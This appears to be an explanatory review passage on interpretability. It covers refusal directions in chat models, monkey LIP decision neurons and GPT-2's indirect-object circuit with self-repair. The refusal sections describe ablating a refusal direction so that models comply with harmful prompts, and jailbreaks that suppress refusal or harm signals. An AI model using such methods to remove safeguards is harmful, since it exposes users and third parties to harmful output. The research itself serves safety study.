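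The finer intervention also showed that the direction is used for more than refusal, at least in Phi-4 Mini. Ablating it in all upstream components lowered the model's score by 22 points on a general knowledge test and 28 on a mathematics test. Restricting the intervention to the subset, and to about half of the stream's coordinates, lowered each score by less than 2 points. In the other three models, neither version lowered either score by more than 3 points.

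To see what each component contributes, Siu and colleagues used the fact that the stream is a sum. Let r_c be the difference between component c's average output on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Its share of the refusal direction is

α_c = (r_c · r) / ‖r‖²

and the shares of all upstream components add up to 1. Those of the chosen subsets added up to only 0.50 to 0.63. The dropped components therefore write much of the direction even though ablating them alone has little effect in two of the models.

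Attention blocks had the largest individual shares. They tended to write towards refusal on harmful prompts, while on harmless ones they wrote little towards it, or wrote against it. Most MLP blocks wrote towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. Siu and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks supply a steady background signal, which attention adjusts to the content of the request.

Two MLP blocks in Qwen3 4B had negative shares, which the team interprets as writing against refusal. Yet leaving either one out of the intervention made it about 10 percentage points less effective, which is odd if the blocks oppose refusal. The formula for the shares may explain this. If a block writes +2 along the direction on harmful prompts and +3 on harmless ones, its share is negative, but ablating it still removes a push of 2 towards refusal on the harmful prompts. Alternatively, the blocks may change their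 output once the intervention has changed their input. The two blocks reduce the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but it is less clear that they oppose refusal when a request is harmful.

### About half of the dimensions

Siu and colleagues then worked at a finer level, the individual coordinates of the residual stream. They kept the largest entries of r until these held 95% of its squared length, which took 51 to 54% of the coordinates. Intervening with only these coordinates, on the chosen subset of components, preserved 86 to 99% of the full effect. They take this as a sign that refusal lines up with particular coordinates, unlike superposed concepts, which spread across many.

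That conclusion seems too strong, because nearly any direction would pass the same test. If a vector's entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the largest 55% by absolute value account for about 95% of its squared length, so a random direction needs hardly more coordinates than the refusal direction does.

As a control, the team also rotated r at random and kept the same number of its largest entries. The effect fell to between 1 and 11% of normal. But they rotated r without rotating the activations, which made it an unrelated direction that would probably have failed even with all its coordinates. The finding that half of the dimensions suffice is therefore correct but is weak evidence about how the model organises refusal. The evidence about components is more informative.

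### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Components outside Siu's subsets may also contribute to refusal. Suppose, for example, that ten components each write +1 along the refusal direction when a request is harmful, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 6.

Ten components normally contribute equally to the refusal, but the direction controls it completely. Ablating any one component leaves a total of 9, and the model still refuses, so no single component is necessary. Ablating any of the 210 possible sets of four leaves 6, which is enough to make the model comply, though no such set could produce a refusal alone because it writes only 4. On a harmless prompt, where the total is 0, adding 7 along the direction makes the model refuse without any contribution from the ten components.

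A search like Siu's would return one of the 210 sets, depending on how it broke ties. In the real models, two or more components were nearly tied at 55 to 73% of the search steps. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 components in each model appeared in all four versions of its subset, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. The effect varied by at most 2.8 percentage points. Real components are evidently not interchangeable, but each reported subset is one of several that work about equally well, as they acknowledge.

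Siu and colleagues also found that when they started with a large set of ablated components, sparing any one of them made almost no difference, so no single component could restore refusal while the others were ablated. One component could still be necessary, but researchers can test that only by ablating it in an otherwise intact model. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, did this with individual attention heads and found that ablating just one could greatly weaken a model's refusals. The heads' contributions must therefore be quite unequal. Siu's experiment could not have shown this, because an attention block pools all the heads in its layer.

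Zhou and colleagues found some of the same safety heads in models fine-tuned from a common base model, which suggests that training before the safety stage partly determines where these heads are. Ablation tests can miss heads that matter, because other heads may compensate for the ablated one.

### Several directions with one effect

The refusal direction may not be unique either. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions, which they call concept cones, can each mediate refusal. More recent work suggests why this needn't contradict the original result.

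Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including help with crimes, hate speech, vague questions and tasks that a language model cannot perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed in wording. The direction from vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from harmful requests produced moral or legal objections.

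The results were different for ablation. In Gemma, ablating the direction from any one category removed between 0 and 14% of refusals on a pooled set of harmful prompts, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81%.

An example with two coordinates reproduces this pattern. Suppose the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 4, and the second coordinate determines the style of the refusal. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Starting from (0, 0), adding five times either direction raises the first coordinate to 5, so the model refuses, but in a different style for each. Suppose a harmful request has activation (10, 0). Ablating (1, 1) leaves (5, −5), and the model still refuses because the first coordinate is above 4. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0), so the model complies.

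Adding a direction therefore works if it partly overlaps with the part of the activations that determines whether the model refuses, while ablation works reliably only if the direction matches that part closely. The cosines also fit this account. Two directions of equal length have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a component that makes up half of their squared length and are otherwise orthogonal.

Joad's evidence has some weaknesses. At the intervention strengths used in the main results, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves little room for differences between the directions to appear. Weaker interventions showed a similar trade-off, though the directions from vague or impossible requests took effect more gradually. The ablation results are also hard to reconcile. Ablating a safety direction reportedly eliminated most safety refusals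 and left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for vague or impossible requests. But on the pooled prompts, ablating the main safety direction removed less than 2% of Gemma's refusals.

To see what the directions share, Joad and colleagues looked for SAE features that were active more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. A small core of features recurred across categories. Many others appeared in only one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers or for brief replies saying that the model doesn't understand. Steering with the average of ten refusal features again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so looking only at a single direction misses real differences between kinds of refusal. The feature labels are less reliable, since a language model helped write them and gave several core features a harm-related meaning in one dataset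 and a capability-related one in another.

### Unsafe requests and unanswerable ones

Differences between directions can also come from the prompts. A request for help with fraud and a question too vague to answer differ in topic and wording, and the difference in means includes those differences too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had an unsafe prompt, an unanswerable prompt (for example, one asking about something fictional), and a nearly identical control for each that the model should answer.

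The directions for safety refusals and for "I do not know" refusals reached a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. This is higher than most of Joad's values, which suggests that differences in topic account for some of the variety Joad found. The comparison is loose, because Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them, but this isn't separate evidence because it follows from the cosine. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the projection is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for vectors at right angles.

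Probes transferred unevenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals separated unanswerable prompts from their controls with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on unanswerable prompts reached only 58 to 63% on the unsafe ones. In the last layers, the two directions diverged, with one favouring words about what information is available and the other favouring words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies the grounds. The shared component supports the first half of this account. The order is less certain, since the gap between the probes already appears in early layers. The late divergence may reflect the choice of words for a reason the model had already represented.

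The shared part seems to continue after the layer where researchers intervene. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three refusal vectors that they had obtained by different training methods, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. They searched for the connections between later components that carry each vector's effect, and scored a set of connections C by its faithfulness:

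faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the steered reply over its ordinary one. In the steered model, m(M) is the value of m with the vector's effect kept on every connection, m(C) is the value with it kept only on those in C, and m(∅) is the value with it kept on none. For the difference-in-means vector, about 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85. Connections found with one vector also worked for the others, while random sets twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.1.

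So quite different vectors can act through the same later connections. Cheng and colleagues compared the vectors in only two small models and added all three at the same layer, so other routes to refusal may exist. Still, their result and Joad's mixed direction both support the view that many directions can trigger one largely shared process, with some separate parts that affect the refusal's reasons and wording.

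### Whether a refusal rests on recognised harm

The choice of unit determines which questions about safety these studies can answer.

| Unit | Safety question |
|---|---|
| One direction in the residual stream | Can a simple change to the activations switch refusal on or off? |
| Separate directions at separate tokens | Did the model register harm in a request that it accepted? |
| Attention and MLP blocks, or single heads | Which parts supply the refusal signal, and which stop doing so when refusal fails? |
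| SAE features | Does the refusal cite harm, missing information or inability? |

Neither counting refusals nor ablating the refusal direction can show whether a model recognised harm or reacted to surface cues such as alarming words. In Zhao's clusters at the end of the instruction, harmless requests that the models wrongly refused lay near other harmless requests. This suggests that the models had registered these requests as harmless and that something other than recognised harm triggered the refusals.

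Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what refusal depends on, using 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 7B. Patches between the two requests in each pair covered a growing portion of a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing with the portion patched, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the patch included a single harm direction. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

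This suggests that OLMo-3 refuses based on a narrow harm signal rather than its wider moral knowledge. The moral subspace also forms earlier, during pretraining, whereas the refusal direction arises mostly in the later training that turns a base model into a chat model. But a narrow signal isn't necessarily superficial, and the unexplained three-quarters could include surface cues, the model's knowledge of its rules, or both. The result also differed across models, since refusal in Llama 3.1 did respond to broad moral content and the result for Qwen2.5 was unclear.

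A model can retain some information about harm when it fails to refuse. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and Zhao and colleagues found that some of them weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains strong. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, a classifier that reads the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) traces a similar pattern to specialised heads. Some early heads become inactive during successful jailbreaks, while heads in the middle layers continue to signal harm.

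*HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harmfulness direction as well as the refusal direction, so an operator can't count on the harmfulness signal surviving a jailbreak. As a defence, it proposes fine-tuning the model to couple the two directions, both in the prompt and throughout the reply. If this works as intended, the model should be more likely to stop when the harmfulness direction activates partway through an answer.

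## Decision neurons that seem to ramp or step when trials are averaged

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by averaging activations over 128 harmful instructions. The average shows what those activations have in common, but no single one has to look like it. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they average a neuron's firing over repeated trials. In research on how monkeys make simple decisions, averaging led to a dispute about neurons that researchers had recorded spike by spike.

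### A decision about moving dots

The monkey watches a patch of moving dots and judges whether they drift left or right overall. Only some of the dots move together, while the rest reappear at random places. The share that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. The monkey answers by moving its eyes to a target on the left or right.

A standard explanation of these choices is the drift-diffusion model, in which the animal adds up noisy evidence until the total, x, reaches a bound. In each short interval Δt,

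Δx = μ Δt + σ √Δt ε

Here the drift μ depends on the direction and strength of the motion, ε is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the random part. When the motion is weak, the drift is small, so x takes longer to reach a bound and more often reaches the wrong one. Monkeys are also slower and less accurate when the motion is weak.

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, contains neurons that each fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular region of space, called the neuron's response field. When one of the targets lies in that field, the neuron's average firing climbs before the monkey chooses that target and falls before it chooses the other. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes how stronger motion makes the climb steeper, and how firing reaches a common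 level just before the eye movement. The averaged firing looks very much like evidence accumulating to a bound.

### Two mechanisms with the same average

Suppose a neuron's firing rate starts at 20 spikes per second and ends at 40. In the first four rows of the table, the rate jumps from 20 to 40 at a different time on each trial. In the last row, it climbs steadily on every trial.

| Firing rate (spikes per second) | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms |
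|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 250 ms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Jump at 350 ms | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Jump at 450 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Jump at 550 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Average of the four jumps | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Steady climb on every trial | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

The average can't distinguish the two mechanisms. It also removes the random part of drift-diffusion, which is supposed to explain why a monkey chooses differently when it sees equally strong motion twice. (An average over token positions in a language model can blur a sudden step in the same way.)

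Single trials would show whether a neuron's firing rate ramps or steps if researchers could see the rate, but they see only spikes. In a 50-millisecond window, a neuron fires one spike on average at the lower rate and two at the higher. If the spikes are random around those averages, it fires two or more 26% of the time at the lower rate, and one or none 41% of the time at the higher. An electrode can time each spike very precisely, but a single trial has too few spikes to show when the rate changed, or whether it changed suddenly.

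### Fitting steps and ramps to single trials

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two statistical models to spikes from individual trials, using 40 LIP neurons whose average firing ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows drift-diffusion and stays at an upper bound if it reaches it. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an undecided level and jumps once, at a random time, to a high or low level.

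Neither model specifies the exact path of the rate on a given trial. The team used random sampling to average over the possible paths and calculate how probable each model made the recorded spikes. They compared the models with the deviance information criterion (DIC):

D(θ) = −2 log p(spikes | θ)

DIC = D̄ + (D̄ − D(θ̄))

Here θ is the set of model parameters, D̄ is the average of D over the parameter values that the data make plausible, and θ̄ is the average of those values. The term in brackets penalizes flexibility, and a lower DIC is better.

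The stepping model had the lower DIC for 31 of the 40 neurons. A difference of more than 10 usually counts as strong support, and 25 neurons favored stepping by that much, while six favored ramping. The stepping model also better predicted how the variance of the spike counts changed during a trial. The direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choices better than the number of spikes did, even though the fits did not use those choices.

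When Latimer and colleagues lined up the trials at the inferred steps, the smooth ramp became a sharp jump. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out ramps. Lining up noisy trials where each seems to jump tends to produce a jump in the average even if the underlying activity ramps.

### How the comparison may have favoured steps

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a *Comment* on the study, objected that the ramping model was too rigid because every ramp had to start at the same moment in the trial, while the stepping model could place its jump at whatever time best fit the spikes. The trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the monkey's accuracy did not improve with longer viewing. They estimate that the monkey accumulated evidence for about 70 to 310 milliseconds, depending on the assumptions. This accumulation could have started at different times on different trials.

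The ramping model also had no lower stopping point, as Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) explain in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*. When the motion strongly favours the target outside the response field, these neurons' average rate falls and then levels off at about 10 spikes per second. In the model, a falling rate could only continue towards zero, which made late spikes very improbable. Four spikes in 400 milliseconds have a probability of about 20% at 10 spikes per second, but only 0.07% at 1 spike per second. A few ordinary late spikes could therefore count heavily against the model, even if the rate had ramped while the monkey was deciding.

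Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this with simulated neurons that were built to ramp. The original code correctly classified all but one of the simulations. After they added a constant 10 spikes per second, it strongly favoured stepping. The real neurons fit this explanation too. Ramps better described five of the nine neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second, but only four of the other 31. These results show that the comparison was biased, but they don't establish that the neurons ramp.

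Shadlen and colleagues also cited experiments in which the average firing of LIP neurons on slow trials climbs well before the monkey answers. If the neurons all stepped at the end of the decision, their firing should stay neutral until just before the answer. The climb could still come from neurons that step at different times within a trial. In another task, however, monkeys saw a series of shapes that each counted for or against a target, and LIP neurons changed their firing by a graded amount with each shape. Later shapes did not have less effect than earlier ones, although they should have if each neuron could step only once, because more neurons would already have stepped.

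Latimer and colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* that these points concerned extrapolations they had not made and were not relevant to their finding. That seems a reasonable answer to evidence from other tasks, but it is a weaker answer to a flaw in the ramping model, because their finding was that stepping outperformed that particular model.

Several of the original researchers later improved both models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019). Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues first allowed for more realistic spiking, and stepping still described more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and an output that flattens at high values, and it described roughly as many neurons as stepping did.

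That result was not clear evidence for gradual accumulation, because many of the fitted ramps had a very large random component. A firing rate that wanders quickly to the flat part of its range looks much like a step. Zoltowski and colleagues conclude that ramping and stepping may be less distinct than the dispute implied.

### Many neurons during one decision

A neuron's firing on a single trial can be divided into three parts. For neuron i on trial j,

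r_ij(t) = m(t) + s_j(t) + e_ij(t)

Here m is the response common to all trials, s_j is how far similar neurons jointly depart from it on trial j, and e_ij is noise in the individual neuron. Averaging one neuron over many trials leaves only m, because s_j changes from trial to trial. If we instead average many similar neurons on one trial, we get m + s_j, and s_j could explain that trial's choice. With 20 neurons like the one in the table, the expected total spike counts in 50 milliseconds rise from 1 and 2 to 20 and 40. If the neurons' noise is independent, these totals vary by only about 4 to 6 spikes, so the two rates are easy to tell apart.

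Such recordings were hard to make in LIP because response fields there have little or no anatomical organization, so neurons with the same field are scattered (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*). A long probe with hundreds of contacts can record enough neurons to include many that share a field. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare recording many neurons at once to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of one bird turn many times.

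Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used such probes in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*. They recorded 1,084 LIP neurons in two monkeys over eight sessions, 54 to 203 at a time. The monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready, so each trial had a reaction time as well as a choice. The team reduced the activity at each moment to one weighted sum, as a linear probe does, and chose the weights in several ways. One set of weights gave the sum that best matched a straight ramp on each trial. Another was the first principal component, which captures the most variance in the neurons' average responses. The simplest was a plain average of the neurons whose response fields covered the target on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, only 9 to 34 per session. These three methods produced similar signals.

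The signals showed the familiar ramps when averaged over trials. On single trials, they wandered up and down and gradually spread apart. Searching for a ramp could have produced some of this pattern, but the other two methods did not involve such a search.

Steinemann and colleagues also compared the signal's statistics with those of unbounded diffusion, in which variance grows in proportion to time and the correlation between values at times s and t (with s earlier) is √(s/t). After they adjusted for variance from other sources, the recordings came close to both predictions.

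These two statistics are weaker evidence against steps than they seem. Suppose a signal starts at zero and jumps once by an amount h, up or down with equal probability, at a time chosen uniformly at random between 0 and T. Its variance at time t is h²t/T, which also grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between its values at s and t is again √(s/t). Unlike a diffusing signal, however, its values would cluster at three levels: −h, 0 and h. The wandering traces favour diffusion, but a direct comparison with a population that steps together would be more convincing.

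The link with behaviour is stronger evidence that the signal matters. The team measured the signal between 200 and 550 milliseconds on difficult trials where the monkey took at least 670 milliseconds to answer. When the signal was higher, the monkey was more likely to choose the target those neurons favour, and tended to choose it sooner. Both relationships grew stronger over time. The value at 550 milliseconds accounted for much of what the earlier values predicted, as expected if the signal is a running total.

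Steinemann and colleagues also trained a decoder only to predict when an eye movement to one target was about to occur. It predicted which target the monkey would choose almost as well as a decoder trained to do so. In this task, one number seems to capture most of the information about the choice and its timing.

The weighted sums revealed this signal, but the weights did not show which neurons mattered most. Neurons with a target in their response field produced nearly as good a signal alone, yet the researchers had identified them from a separate eye-movement task, not from their weights. The researchers also found 77 neurons that responded to the direction of the dots. These neurons responded about 100 milliseconds earlier and had a weak effect on choice that did not grow with time, as expected if they supply the evidence and the target neurons add it up.

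### What is still disputed

The population recordings do not show whether individual neurons ramp. If the first four rows of the table were four neurons on one trial, their average would climb smoothly even though each neuron stepped. Latimer and colleagues raised this possibility in 2015. The experiment with shapes is evidence against it, but a weighted sum alone cannot rule it out.

Other recordings show that a single decision can involve both a gradual process and an abrupt one. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), rats listened to clicks from the left and right and turned towards the side with more. Activity in their frontal cortex and striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, first followed the clicks and then abruptly changed course. Clicks before the change affected the rat's choice, while later ones had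 essentially no effect.

The timing of this change varied so much that averaging over trials turned it into a smooth curve. Luo and colleagues could detect the change in only about a third of trials. Their model also produces both types of neuron from one process. Neurons that are equally involved before and after the change show ramps, while those mainly involved after it show steps. How far this applies to LIP is uncertain, since the species, brain areas and task all differ.

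The one-dimensional signal that Steinemann and colleagues found may also depend on their task, in which a single eye movement reported both when the monkey decided and what it decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, trained monkeys to look at a neutral target when they had decided and to indicate the direction only later. In 3,566 LIP neurons, the signals for when and what the monkey decided lay at nearly right angles and came from largely different neurons.

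Researchers also dispute whether LIP activity causes the choice. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes that silencing LIP changed monkeys' free choices of target but did not affect their judgements of motion in an earlier experiment. LIP activity could predict a choice without causing it, for example if LIP receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere.

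*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the missing effect. The researchers silenced LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys, covering about 1.5 times the volume that earlier experiments had, and tracked the effects trial by trial. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often. This bias had nearly disappeared by about 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. The bias also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received the drug muscimol.

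Averaging over the whole session would have hidden much of this effect. The recovery suggests that other areas can take over, much as other attention heads sometimes compensate for an ablated one. A null result therefore does not show that LIP normally plays no role in the decision.

The experiment is less informative about what LIP contributes. Silencing it mainly shifted choices away from one side and did not consistently make the monkeys worse at judging the evidence. LIP may accumulate evidence for one target while the intact hemisphere continues to do so for both, or it may affect how much weight the monkey gives to one side of space. A more selective test would silence only the LIP neurons that respond to the direction of the dots and check whether the accumulated signal stops growing, but Steinemann and colleagues say manipulating those neurons is not yet feasible.

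## How GPT-2 names the indirect object: cancelling heads and pooled token positions

Monkeys recovered within a few hundred trials of having LIP silenced, possibly because other brain areas took over. A language model can compensate for a silenced part within a single run, without any learning. Researchers noticed this in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, while working out how it continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

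Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To their knowledge, nobody had explained a natural behaviour of a language model in such detail before. Current models are far larger than GPT-2, but researchers still use the task to test new methods. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it to test whether circuits explain a model's errors, with 60,000 prompts, 640 of which the model gets wrong.

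### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 gives every candidate for the next token a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

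At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Positions whose keys match the query better get more weight. The head then sums the values from all these positions using these weights and writes the result to the residual stream.

The team worked backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or another head's query. The table shows the seven classes of head they found. A label such as 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.

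| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Marks "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the same repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
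| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | Matters mainly when the name movers are missing |

Together, the first five classes find the repeated name, rule it out and output the other one. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) tell the name movers both which name to avoid and where it first appeared. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit

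logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. Similarly, t is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it comes from a random name and −1 if it is reversed. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position of the first "John" has a larger effect than the name itself.

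If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the explanation, though the team admits that someone could have thought of adding such a sentence without knowing the circuit.

### Heads that lower the right answer

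In layer 10, head 10.0 raises the logit of "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. Their effects partly cancel, like those of the pair that added +3.0 and −2.8 in the earlier example, so the layer's total doesn't show that the two heads act in opposite directions.

Cancellation can also make an incomplete circuit look accurate. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that lacked the negative and backup heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The smaller circuit left out both influences that raise the logit difference and influences that lower it, which probably helped keep its total close to the model's. It matched the model less well when the team removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and the model, because the model kept much more of its performance.

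*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it usually improves the model's predictions. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the right answer is a name already in the text, so the same mechanism appears to hurt the model's prediction.

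McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating everything the head does except copy suppression. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_ablated is the average when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced by its mean. The share was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does across varied text. Someone who studied only the indirect-object task would have found the right head but misunderstood what it does.

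The two negative heads also show how ablating one head at a time can understate its role. Within the 26-head circuit, the logit difference was 3.27 with only 10.7 removed, 3.13 with only 11.10 removed, and 4.07 with both removed. Wang and colleagues report inconsistent values for the intact circuit, about 3.10 in the main text but 2.62 in an appendix table. With 3.10 as the baseline, the separate removals raise the logit difference by a total of 0.20, while removing both heads raises it by 0.97. With 2.62, the increases are 1.16 and 1.45. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but with either baseline the separate effects add up to less than the joint effect.

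Copy suppression explains why. Head 10.7 normally weakens the prediction of "Mary" before it reaches layer 11. When 10.7 is missing, the prediction is still strong at that point, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

### Self-repair after ablation

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers at once. Instead, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Later heads had changed what they wrote, an effect now called self-repair. The result of an ablation is therefore a sum:

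total change = loss of the head's direct effect + response of later components

If a head directly adds 3.0 to the right answer's score, but later heads add an extra 2.8 when it is ablated, the ablation lowers the score by only 0.2. Path patching from the head straight to the logits would still measure the full 3.0, because it holds the other heads fixed.

To find out which heads were responsible, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. A head's share of the self-repair is

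share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

with the sum taken over all the heads downstream. A head that goes from −2.0 to −0.5 contributes as much repair as one that goes from 0 to 1.5. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the repair by pushing less against "Mary" once the name movers had stopped promoting her. Backup heads work differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops.

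"Backup" is a loose label for heads 9.0 and 9.7. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing heads from layers 9 and 10 can't change their output. Their measured effect can still change, because the model rescales the final residual stream before it computes the logits. After the ablation, Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using an arbitrary cut-off, and found that the exact choice mattered little.

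One suspected cause of self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. In that model, knocking out an entire attention layer made another attention layer compensate, which means that testing larger units does not avoid self-repair.

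Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the direct effects of individual heads with the effects of ablating them, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but ablating them still left a small, noticeable loss.

Redundancy makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their circuit and the whole model differently. Removing some sets left the circuit's logit difference and the model's as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain what the circuit was missing.

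### Adding scores over token positions

Wang and colleagues found by hand where in the sentence each head acts. Automatic methods usually score the connections between components, called edges, and add up each edge's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows how this pooling distorts the search for circuits, much as averaging over trials can misrepresent how a neuron behaves.

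An edge runs from a component u to a later component v that reads u's output. Its importance is the change in some measure M, such as the logit difference, when the edge carries its value from a different input x′. Testing every edge directly would be slow, since GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on a typical indirect-object prompt when each position counts separately. Edge attribution patching uses a linear approximation instead:

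g(e) = M(x | e = e_x′) − M(x) ≈ (z_u* − z_u) · ∇_v M(x)

Here z_u is u's output on the original input, z_u* is its output on the other input, and ∇_v M(x) is the gradient, which gives the change in M per unit change in v's input. If only one coordinate of u's output changes, by 0.5, and the gradient there is 2, the edge's score is 1. The approximation is less reliable when a large change makes the model respond nonlinearly.

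The table gives invented scores for three edges at four positions.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| B | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Edge A has the strongest effect at any single position but ranks last when the scores are summed across positions, because its two effects cancel. Edge B ranks first because its small effects at every position add up.

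Haklay and colleagues measured both problems with pooling token positions on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation across positions, and 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% differed between the rankings. When they changed only the sample of prompts, 3.9% differed. The same comparison for the tendency to favour weak, widespread effects gave 17.5%, against 3.6% when only the prompts changed.

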